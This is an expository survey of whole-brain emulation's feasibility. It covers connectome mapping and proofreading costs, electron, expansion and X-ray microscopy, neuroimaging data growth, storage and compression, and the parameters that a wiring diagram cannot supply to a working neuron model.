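Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years.

That rate doesn't apply to mammals, because their neurons are bigger and more branched. The male fly has about 500 cubic micrometres of imaged tissue per neuron, and the mouse sample has over 8,000. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. He calculates that to map a whole brain for around $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

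In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading would make up at least 95% of the total, at $100 to $300 per neuron. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

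Those figures rest on the assumption that proofreading already costs less than it usually has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex takes 40 hours, which costs $400 at an outsourced wage of $10 an hour. Large cortical neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average per neuron across a whole brain should be lower.

The strongest evidence that proofreading costs can fall greatly comes from PATHFINDER, a system that Google researchers and collaborators described in 2025. It generates many possible ways to assemble fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of verified neurons, then uses a larger region of the image to assess whether each result has a plausible shape. On one set of high-quality images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER reduced errors in tracing axons about tenfold and made proofreading up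 to 84 times faster.

Dividing the Wellcome estimate for proofreading by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million, close to the estimated cost of imaging. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 people working for a year. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to $74 million.

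Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that AI has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre. The calculation supports their conclusion only if the best result holds for other tissue. They say that others still need to confirm the 84-fold gain on different datasets and microscopes. A whole brain contains regions with very different cells, and damaged slices would cause errors that don't occur in the best images.

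Other researchers have reported smaller but useful gains. In a newer sample of mouse hippocampus, proofreading one type of axon became five times more efficient, which suggests a cost of about $80 for a large cortical neuron. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that steers along a fibre like a vehicle, avoiding the membranes. Its developers estimated that it could correct errors at 1/400 of the cost of human proofreading with the same accuracy, and it resolved splits 3.5 times better than flood-filling networks. *Autoproof* reports a method that would have provided 90% of the value of one fly proofreading workflow at 80% less cost. These figures don't form a trend, because each group used different images, tissue and amounts of computing power.

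In mid-2026, specialists still regarded proofreading as the main obstacle. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant cost, and *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) calls it the step that limits the speed of the whole process. So the saving had not yet reached ordinary projects. It may do so quickly, since every correction can also train software, and Brown and colleagues released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for such training. Martinez and colleagues try to save money differently, by tracking how a map's overall statistics settle during proofreading so that a team can stop once further corrections would make little difference to its analysis.

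### Electron, expansion and X-ray microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they blur details finer than about 250 nanometres across and 550 in depth. Expansion microscopy makes finer details visible by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a piece of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and moves the parts of each cell farther apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. Repeating the process with another gel enlarges the tissue further.

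A light microscope can resolve details of about 250 nanometres across and 550 in depth, so expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction should improve its resolution to about 16 and 34 nanometres. LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, came fairly close, at about 20 and 50 nanometres. They traced neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus with flood-filling networks and human proofreading, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge the accuracy comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. LICONN can also label particular proteins in the same tissue, which electron microscopy mostly can't do.

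The table compares how much tissue one machine can image in a month. Voxels per second alone would be misleading, because ion-beam, multi-beam and light microscopes use different voxel sizes.

| Method | Voxel size in nm | Tissue per machine per month | Fine enough to trace wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam electron microscope, male fly | 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.0009 mm³ | yes |
| Transmission electron microscope, 2020 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 0.028 mm³ | yes |
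| 61-beam electron microscope, human sample | 4 × 4 × 33 | 0.095 mm³ | yes |
| Improved transmission electron microscope, 2024 | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 0.2 mm³, projected | yes |
| 91-beam electron microscope | 10 × 10 × 10 | 0.5 mm³, at 200 million voxels a second | yes |
| LICONN on a standard light microscope | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 0.11 mm³, if it never stopped | yes |
| X-ray, SYNAPSE project | 300 × 300 × 300 | about 44,000 mm³, at 1 mm³ a minute | no |

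LICONN records about 17 million voxels a second, far fewer than a 91-beam electron microscope. But its voxels are larger, so it covers tissue about as fast as the 61-beam electron microscope, costing about $4 million, that imaged the human sample. This comparison is biased towards LICONN, because its rate comes from a 6.5-hour run, while the human sample took 326 days. Even so, it suggests that faster light microscopes could make expansion competitive with electron microscopy.

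Expansion is difficult to scale up to whole brains. LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres, or one 500,000th of a mouse brain. A 16-fold expansion in every direction increases volume 4,096 times, so a mouse brain would swell to about two litres. Collins and colleagues note that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. Researchers would have to cut such brains into pieces, and the swollen gel can distort or tear.

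Expansion also lets researchers identify neurons by colour. E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes, in which a virus gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that researchers can stain. Software could then match two pieces of a neuron across a gap without tracing every nanometre between them. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. In a human brain, more than 2,000 neurons would share each code, but they would usually be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would form a synapse with a neuron that has the same code.

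Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. When injected into the blood, one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the proteins also have to spread evenly to the far ends of each axon. Nobody has shown that barcodes work across a whole mammalian brain. Barcodes would also be difficult to use in people because they require genetic changes in a living animal.

X-rays can pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so they avoid most of the slicing. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories with synchrotrons (large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), has reached 1 cubic millimetre a minute. A human brain would take about 2.3 years at that rate. But at its target resolution of 300 nanometres, SYNAPSE can show where cells are and where large bundles of fibres go, but not individual synapses. Each of its voxels has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre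 cube. In voxels per second, it is only about three times as fast as a 91-beam electron microscope.

Other X-ray methods have resolved individual synapses, with a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but they are much too slow to image a whole brain. Stronger X-rays damage the tissue, which probably limits the resolution to about 10 nanometres even in frozen samples. Scientists also have to compete for time at the few suitable synchrotrons.

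### Whole-mouse maps in late 2026

By late 2026 nobody had published a synaptic map of a whole mouse brain, although some online forum posts describe a planned scan as if it had already happened. Researchers have imaged entire mouse brains with expansion microscopy and X-rays, but not finely enough to trace all the wiring.

Current projects aim to map only part of a mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and, by 2033, to build what a complete map would need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current efforts are targeting 10 cubic millimetres, which is 2% of the brain and ten times the size of the 2025 sample. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described Google's mouse work as mapping a portion of the brain.

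Imaging a whole mouse brain already looks affordable. Collins and colleagues report that four of the improved transmission microscopes, each costing about $500,000, should image a cubic millimetre in 37 days if they run 65% of the time. Two hundred of them would cost $100 million and image a mouse brain in about a year. They would image almost four times as much tissue per dollar of equipment as the 2020 design, a doubling roughly every two years. However, the 2024 speed is a projection, and the calculation leaves out slicing, staff and everything after imaging.

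Schons is more optimistic about the total. He thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are far below the Wellcome estimate. No one has yet combined the three methods on a large piece of tissue, so the lower figure is best read as an engineering goal.

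Some experts would rather make many small maps than one large one. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly map, is leading a $19 million effort to image smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Biologists may learn more from comparing many samples than from mapping a single whole brain, but this approach won't produce the data for a mouse emulation any sooner.

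A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the same 200 microscopes would need about 2,400 years to image it. Schons extrapolates a cost of around $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading by then.

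## How fast brain data is growing, and how much of it is information

Brain scanners and microscopes produce far more data than they did in the 1990s. This growth doesn't necessarily support Kurzweil's forecast, because data can grow for reasons that have little to do with how well a scan shows the brain. A laboratory gets more data if it scans more people, takes images more often or divides each scan into smaller boxes.

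### A doubling every 26 months

In *Human neuroimaging as a “Big Data” science*, Van Horn and Toga (2013) estimated that the amount of data collected for a typical fMRI study had doubled about every 26 months since 1995, based on fMRI articles in what they call representative issues of the journal *NeuroImage*. At that rate, they calculated, the average study would exceed 20 gigabytes by 2015. The figure covers only the raw scans, not the extra files that software creates during analysis.

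The rate is hard to check because the original paper describes its method in a single sentence. It leaves out the number of articles, how the issues were chosen, and how each description of a scan was converted into bytes. Later papers have repeated the result anyway, including *Neuroinformatics challenges to the structural, connectomic, functional and electrophysiological multimodal imaging*. At this rate, twenty years would bring about 9.2 doublings, or 600-fold growth, so 20 gigabytes in 2015 implies only about 33 megabytes in 1995.

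OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain data that opened in 2017, offers a rough test of the forecast. cohort-creator's *Accessible datasets* lists 982 OpenNeuro datasets from 42,233 people and animals, totaling 63 terabytes. That is 64 gigabytes per dataset and 1.5 gigabytes per subject. A typical fMRI study in 2015 had about 22 participants. At 1.5 gigabytes each, their data would total 33 gigabytes. The forecast was therefore about right, and perhaps a little low, as Van Horn and Toga had expected.

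Growth may have slowed since then, but the evidence is weak. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* reports 604 datasets as of October 2021, so the larger count must be more recent. If the average study had kept doubling in size every 26 months from 20 gigabytes in 2015, it would have reached about 150 gigabytes by October 2021, more than twice the archive's average. But that average includes many older studies, and almost a quarter of the archive's datasets contain no MRI.

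### Why fMRI studies got bigger

The amount of raw data in a study is

participants × images per participant × voxels per image × bytes per voxel

and the first three have all increased. In the 1990s, a scanner typically took one fMRI image every four seconds and often covered only part of the brain. By the mid-2000s, two seconds was usual, and by 2013 some scanners could take several images of the whole head per second. *How Big Data and High-performance Computing Drive Brain Science* gives an improvement from four seconds to one, and from voxels of 5 cubic millimetres to voxels of 1.

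Researchers also collect more kinds of image. Diffusion MRI, for example, tracks the direction water drifts through tissue, which indicates where bundles of nerve fibres run. Early scans measured the drift in 6 directions and later ones in up to 512, producing up to 85 times as many images of the same tissue with no reduction in voxel size.

The table divides the 600-fold growth between these causes.

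| Change, roughly 1995 to 2015 | Growth in data | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels shrink from 5 to 1 mm³ | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| An image every second instead of every 4 seconds | 4-fold | 2.0 |
| Participants increase from about 7 to 22 | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Everything else, such as longer sessions and extra scans | about 10-fold | 3.3 |
| Total at one doubling per 26 months | 600-fold | 9.2 |

This is a rough estimate, since the figures for voxels and speed describe good scanners. Many laboratories still used voxels 2 or 3 millimetres wide (8 or 27 cubic millimetres), and for them smaller voxels account for less of the growth. Even with the generous figures in the table, smaller voxels account for only a quarter of the doublings.

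The amount of information also grows more slowly than the number of bytes. The blood response is so slow that images taken a second apart are largely the same. Taking four times as many images helps separate the signal from breathing and other noise, but it doesn't give four times as much information about what neurons are doing.

### How many people researchers scan

The number of participants per study has grown much more slowly than the data. Szucs and Ioannidis (2020), in *Sample size evolution in neuroimaging research*, recorded the number of participants in the most cited MRI studies published between 1990 and 2012. For fMRI experiments on a single group of healthy adults, the median was 12, and the yearly median rose by 0.74 participants a year. In 270 papers from four leading journals, they found medians of 23 in 2017 and 24 in 2018, almost exactly on the earlier trend line.

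This growth is linear, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. At 0.74 participants a year, the median study takes 16 years to grow from 12 participants to 24, and another 32 years to reach 48. Szucs and Ioannidis calculate that a study needs 74 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at the kind of strict statistical threshold fMRI requires. At that rate, the median study would not reach 74 participants until the 2080s.

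Researchers who develop software for analysing scans use much larger samples. Kiryati and Landau (2021), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, examined nine years of papers from MICCAI, a leading conference in that field. The average number of people in an fMRI dataset grew by 32% a year between 2011 and 2019, doubling every two and a half years. They used the geometric mean, which a few enormous datasets affect less than they would an ordinary average. Before the 2019 conference, they had published a forecast of 168 people for that year, with a range of 105 to 268. The actual figure fell within that range, a test that few of the growth rates in this field have passed.

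The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In most of the studies that Szucs and Ioannidis examined, researchers had scanned their own volunteers, which is expensive. Kiryati and Landau counted everyone in the dataset a paper used, even if another group had done the scanning, so the same person can be counted in many papers. The number of people per analysis can therefore grow exponentially while the number a typical laboratory scans grows slowly.

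The largest collection is UK Biobank, a British health study that finished scanning its 100,000th volunteer in July 2025. The project took 11 years and cost about £62 million, or £620 per person. Each volunteer's visit lasted about five hours and produced more than 12,000 MRI images of the brain, heart and abdomen, so the collection contains over a billion images. UK Biobank describes it as more than ten times bigger than anything before it. The project plans to scan 60,000 of the volunteers again by 2029. It expected to complete about 20,000 of these repeat scans by the end of 2025, but its website lists repeat images from only 3,000 people as available to researchers.

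UK Biobank's online platform holds over 30 petabytes of data (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), but brain imaging is only one source. Borfitz (2024), in *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*, reports that genome sequences produce the most data. If each volunteer's brain scans took up 1.5 gigabytes, the average per subject in OpenNeuro, the scans of all 100,000 volunteers would total about 150 terabytes, or half a per cent of the platform's data.

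A collection like this is valuable for medicine because it shows how brains differ and how they change with age and disease. It is much less useful for brain emulation, because a hundred thousand scans with voxels of a millimetre or more can't be combined into one scan with voxels of 10 nanometres. Each scan comes from a different brain, and none contains the finer detail.

### The size of a microscopy dataset

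Microscopy produces far more data than MRI. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10¹⁵ voxels and fills a petabyte if each voxel takes one byte. UK Biobank's brain scans are estimated to total 150 terabytes, which would hold microscopy images of only 0.15 cubic millimetres of tissue at that resolution, about the size of a grain of sand.

According to *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (2025), microscopy datasets have grown from gigabytes for the worm *C. elegans* to terabytes for the adult fruit fly and petabytes for a cubic millimetre of human or mouse cortex. The Hi-MC project is now imaging an entire mouse hippocampus, and the images will take up about 20 petabytes. Except for the hippocampus, the sizes in petabytes in the next table are calculated by dividing each sample's volume by the voxel volume, assuming one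 byte per voxel.

| Sample | Volume | Voxel in nm | Uncompressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, nervous system | tiny | varied | gigabytes |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.082 mm³ | 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.16 petabytes |
| Mouse cortex | 1 mm³ | 4 × 4 × 40 | 1.6 petabytes |
| Human cortex | 1.05 mm³ | 4 × 4 × 33 | 2 petabytes |
| Mouse hippocampus, in progress | one whole hippocampus | not given | about 20 petabytes |

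The same arithmetic works for a whole brain. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10²⁰ cubic nanometres, and a 10-nanometre cube has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres. So

5 × 10²⁰ / 1,000 = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

which at one byte each is half an exabyte (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes, or 1.2 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the whole world's storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, so one human brain would take up 7.5% of it.

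Published estimates are often about twice as high, at around an exabyte for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human, mainly because electron microscopes usually record more detail within each slice than tracing strictly needs. The voxels of the human cortex sample are only 528 cubic nanometres. At that size, a mouse brain takes 0.95 exabytes and a human brain 2.3 zettabytes. Slightly thinner slices and a larger brain are enough to explain the top of the range, since a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres in slices of 30 nanometres would take 2.8 zettabytes.

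Other estimates are much lower. Collins and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would take only 86 petabytes, less than a tenth of the estimate based on the human cortex sample's voxel size. They assume cubic voxels 18 nanometres across, which they consider about the coarsest that still allow tracing.

Both estimates describe the same brain, so bytes are a poor measure of progress. Halving the edge of a voxel multiplies the data by eight without covering any more of the brain. Smaller voxels may make thin fibres easier to follow, but once software can trace the fibres reliably, further detail only adds more data to store. Better mapping methods can even reduce the amount of data. LICONN, for example, matched the accuracy of electron microscopy with voxels of about 2,400 cubic nanometres. At that size, a mouse brain would take 0.2 exabytes. If researchers eventually trace neurons by their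 protein barcodes, they may be able to use even larger voxels.

### What it costs to store a brain

Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023, according to Collins and colleagues. The costs in the table are for storing one uncompressed copy of each brain's data at that price.

| Voxel in nm | Mouse brain | Cost of disks | Human brain | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 18 × 18 | 86 petabytes | $0.9 million | 206 exabytes | $2.3 billion |
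| 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 (LICONN) | 205 petabytes | $2.3 million | 490 exabytes | $5.4 billion |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 500 petabytes | $5.5 million | 1.2 zettabytes | $13 billion |
| 4 × 4 × 33 | 950 petabytes | $10 million | 2.3 zettabytes | $25 billion |

Backups would multiply these costs by two or three, and the table leaves out electricity, buildings and staff. Even so, disks for a mouse brain would cost little compared with the $200 million to $300 million that the Wellcome Trust estimated for imaging it, though disks for a human brain would be a serious expense.

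Collins and colleagues are encouraged by several decades of exponentially falling storage prices, but the fall has slowed. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom found that the computer memory a dollar buys was doubling about every 1.4 years. A terabyte of hard disk cost roughly $100 in 2009, and disk prices have since halved only about every four and a half years. The price of the disks for a human brain would fall from $13 billion to $100 million in ten years at the faster rate, but in about 30 years at the slower one.

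The price of storage has also fallen more slowly than fMRI data has grown. If the data in a study doubles every 26 months, it roughly quadruples in the time disk prices take to halve, so the cost of storing a study doubles. This hardly matters, because 20 gigabytes of disk space cost about 22 cents in 2023.

Moving the data can be as hard as storing it. A laboratory that imaged a mouse brain at 10 nanometres in one year would produce an average of 16 gigabytes every second. Collins and colleagues doubt that cloud storage would be fast or reliable enough, so they expect each microscope to send its images straight to computers on the same site. Those computers would also have to align and trace the images, which could take enormous working memory. Nobody yet knows how fast software could do this for a whole mammalian brain.

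### How far images can be compressed

Neighbouring voxels are usually similar, so software can store an image in far fewer bytes. The strongest methods use a neural network called an autoencoder. One half of the network turns an image into a short code, and the other half rebuilds an approximate image from it. Collins and colleagues describe one such program that compressed electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without significantly harming later segmentation.

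At that ratio, the data for a mouse brain would shrink from half an exabyte to about 4 petabytes, and for a human brain from 1.2 zettabytes to 9.4 exabytes. The disks for the human brain would cost about $100 million instead of $13 billion. At the recent rate, disk prices would take 30 years to fall that much. Computers could compress the images as they came off the microscope, so a laboratory would never have to store the full uncompressed set.

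*Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* reports higher compression ratios, of up to 1,024. The network has a fixed set of learned patterns and stores only which pattern fits each part of the image. At the highest ratio, software could still outline the cells within a single image (two-dimensional segmentation). The method can also rebuild selected areas in finer detail so that researchers can examine small structures, such as the vesicles that hold a synapse's chemicals.

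Outlining cells in one image is much easier than following an axon through tens of thousands of images. A compression ratio of 1,024 leaves an average of one byte for each 32-by-32-pixel square. If each pixel is 4 nanometres wide, that square is 128 nanometres across, more than twice the width of the finest axons. The network can make up for some of the loss because it has learned what brain tissue usually looks like, but for the same reason it may fill a gap with something plausible that wasn't there. Until somebody shows that images compressed 1,024-fold work for tracing in three dimensions, 128-fold is the safer figure.

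### From images to a list of connections

A wiring diagram takes up far less space than the images it comes from. In its simplest form it is a list with one entry per synapse, giving the neuron that sends the signal and the neuron that receives it. Numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion and 2³⁶ is too few. Each entry therefore needs 74 bits, or a little over 9 bytes. With 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the list for a human brain would come to

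10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 9.25 bytes = 0.9 to 9 petabytes

Recording the position of each synapse to the nearest 10 nanometres would roughly double this. So the wiring of a human brain might fit into a few petabytes, around a hundred-thousandth to a millionth of the 1.2 zettabytes of images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human connectome would take 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes, depending on how much the data is compressed. A laboratory might also want to keep a skeleton of each neuron (lines along the middle of its branches), which takes more space than a bare list but far less than the images.

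The male fly's map has about 125 million connections with both ends on proofread neurons. Each of its 166,691 neurons can be identified by an 18-bit number, so a list giving the two neurons in each connection would take up about 0.56 gigabytes. The uncompressed images take up about 160 terabytes, nearly 300,000 times as much.

The rest of the image data shows the size of each synapse, the thickness of each branch and the position of the glia, any of which a model might need. Kurzweil's estimate for uploading a person, for example, is 125 petabytes, with more than 100 times as many bits per connection as the list. Nobody can say how much of an image is information until experiments show which details affect what a brain does.

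For now, laboratories also need the images to correct their maps. To attach the male fly's remaining loose fragments, they have to go back to the original images.

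## What a wiring diagram leaves out of a working model

A list of every connection in a human brain might fit into a few petabytes, but a computer couldn't run it as a model. A working model also needs the strength of each connection, rules for when each neuron fires, and rules for how experience changes the connections. Dead tissue provides good evidence about some of these properties and very little about the rest.

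### What one neuron needs

Suppose a modeller takes a single neuron from a finished connectome, with a few thousand synapses spread over its branches. The modeller needs to know each synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the neuron) and its strength. In mammalian cortex, excitatory and inhibitory synapses usually look different under an electron microscope. In a 2021 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

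Ion channels are a bigger gap, because electron micrographs don't show which ones a neuron's membrane contains. These protein pores let charged particles through the membrane, and their mix determines whether the neuron fires steadily, in bursts or hardly at all. Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through electrical junctions, which are hard to find with electron microscopy alone.

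Neuromodulators are even harder to model, because their effects don't simply follow the wiring. They include hundreds of neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. The brain has no dedicated way of clearing these, so a single release can alter neurons' responses for a long time. Mutant worms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally in many ways.

| What the model needs | Electron microscopy | Molecular labelling of dead tissue | Recording from living tissue |
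|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of each synapse | often | yes | yes, for a few synapses |
| Strength of each synapse | an estimate from its size | a better estimate, from its receptors | yes, for a few synapses |
| Ion channels | no | which types are present, and where | how they behave together |
| Electrical junctions | hard to see | where they are | how much current they pass |
| Neuromodulation | very little | which chemicals and receptors are present | when neurons release them, and the effect |
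| Plasticity rules | no | the molecules present at one moment | how synapses change |

Expansion microscopy could fill in much of the middle column. In LICONN, researchers labelled one protein at excitatory synapses and another at inhibitory ones, in the same tissue whose wiring they traced. They also trained software to predict where some of the labels would appear from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds. A label for the protein connexin-43 revealed electrical junctions between astrocytes, a type of glia, but junctions between neurons would need a different label. Humans have several hundred genes for ion channels, but one of the more ambitious expansion experiments, in 2020, stained up to 15 targets.

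### Which terms of the equation a scan supplies

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. It treats the membrane as a store of electrical charge with a leak:

C dV/dt = −gV + Σⱼ wⱼ s(t − tⱼ − dⱼ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting level. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second adds up the input from every synapse j. If the neuron on the other side of synapse j spikes at time tⱼ, the input begins after a delay dⱼ, with strength wⱼ (negative for an inhibitory synapse) and time course s. A common choice is s(t) = (t/τ)e^(1 − t/τ), which peaks after a time τ and then fades. When V reaches a threshold θ, the model neuron spikes and V returns to zero.

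| Term | Meaning | Does the scan supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| j | the list of incoming synapses | yes |
| wⱼ | strength and sign of each synapse | roughly |
| dⱼ | delay along the axon | roughly, from its length and thickness |
| C | how much charge the membrane stores | roughly, from its area |
| g | how fast charge leaks away | no, it depends on ion channels |
| s | time course of the response | no, it depends on receptors |
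| θ | voltage at which the neuron spikes | no, it depends on ion channels |

Errors in the missing terms can matter a great deal. Suppose a steady input would raise the voltage to U if the neuron never spiked. The time between spikes is then

T = (C/g) × ln(U / (U − θ))

With C/g at 20 milliseconds, U at 16 millivolts and the threshold θ at 15 millivolts, the neuron fires about 18 times a second. If the true threshold is 10% lower, the neuron fires 27 times a second, and if it is 10% higher, the neuron never fires. Real input fluctuates and would sometimes push the voltage over the higher threshold, so the effect is usually less abrupt.

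More realistic models have more unknowns. The 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model replaces the fixed threshold with equations for sodium and potassium channels. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, to capture what happens in separate branches. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simple model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond, while Hodgkin-Huxley needs a few hundred to well over a thousand.

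### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Modellers usually estimate the missing numbers by fitting, or adjusting them until the model's output matches a recording. They used to do this by hand. Software can now generate thousands of variants and build new ones from the best, or use the same kind of gradual correction that trains artificial neural networks. But many different settings may fit equally well, which neuroscientists call degeneracy.

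Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured this in a model of a small circuit from the lobster's digestive system, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, starting from zero, and used five or six versions of each neuron, all of them realistic when isolated. This made

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

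circuits, and they ran every one. About 4 million, or 20%, produced the bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. On all 15, 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the normal range. These included every possible combination of neurons. All but one of the synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, and the exception was a connection that is also weak in real lobsters.

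Stricter matching hardly narrowed the range of synaptic strengths. In one group of 633 circuits, all 15 features were within 10% of those of a chosen model, yet most synapses still varied over their full range. A modeller could not work out the strengths even from a perfect recording of the rhythm. The strengths did not determine the rhythm either, since circuits with identical synapses but different neurons behaved very differently, and in one of them two of the three neurons were silent. This second result is more worrying for connectomics, because a modeller who knew every connection and its exact strength would still not know what the circuit did.

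Later research suggests that what a scan misses may matter more than what it shows. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports that the same circuit tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. That model has seven chemical synapses, but each of its three neurons has nine separate currents. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their permitted range across a set of model circuits with closely matched rhythms.

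*Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich's critical reply to the 2004 paper, discussed whether a database of models can adequately show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues had themselves called their models only semi-realistic, and they expected fewer circuits to pass if each had to keep working under neuromodulators. But measurements support their main point, since the density of a given channel in the same identifiable neuron differs severalfold between animals.

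Degeneracy partly helps emulation, because a modeller may not need the exact settings of the original brain. But almost 98% of the combinations failed, so the modeller can't just pick settings at random. Circuits that match in one situation may also differ in another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current can expose differences between circuits that had seemed identical. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond to the same disturbance in highly variable and unpredictable ways. This matters for emulation because an emulated person would constantly meet situations that weren't used to fit the model.

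*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* gives some idea of how accurate a model's synapse strengths must be. Researchers kept the wiring of a model fly circuit fixed and added random errors, typically of about 20%, to its synapse strengths. The activity fell into 15 patterns. In three, the neurons were practically silent, and in five, the activity resembled a seizure. Only two had all the key properties that experimenters had seen in flies. These counts don't give a failure rate, because they don't show how often each pattern occurred, but they do show that errors of this size can be enough to break a circuit.

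### What a few recorded neurons add

Recording some of the neurons before scanning the brain could narrow the possibilities. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons would be enough. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to represent a real brain. A second, the student, had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, which training had to adjust until the student's activity matched the teacher's.

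*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, which presents the theory, found that the wiring alone was often not enough for the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. But when the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons came to match the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity of a million neurons contains only a few dozen such patterns, a modest sample might be enough. The theory can also suggest which neurons to record.

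This is one of the most encouraging results for emulation, because researchers may not have to record every neuron. It also limits the relevance of Stevenson and Kording's finding that predictions improve only with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, since their models were built without a wiring diagram.

Real modellers, however, lack the perfect wiring and the right kind of equations that the student has in the theory. In the male fly's map, fewer than half of the connections have both ends on proofread neurons. The recordings also have to come from the same brain as the scan, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare. They add that passive recording is often insufficient, so experimenters may have to switch neurons on and off and see how the others respond. It is unclear how many independent patterns a human brain's activity contains,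 and the largest recordings of single neurons in people cover only a few hundred cells.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked how much neuroscientists would learn if they had all the data they wanted. They studied the MOS 6502, a computer chip from the 1970s, instead of a brain. Another team had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and written a simulation of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor without error, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

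They then applied standard methods from neuroscience to the chip. When they disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game from starting. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others. Each of these performs a simple step, such as part of an addition, that only certain games needed, so calling a few of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be misleading. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the examples shown had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between parts of the chip found some real links but missed an obvious one. Another method identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of these methods came close to explaining how the chip runs a program.

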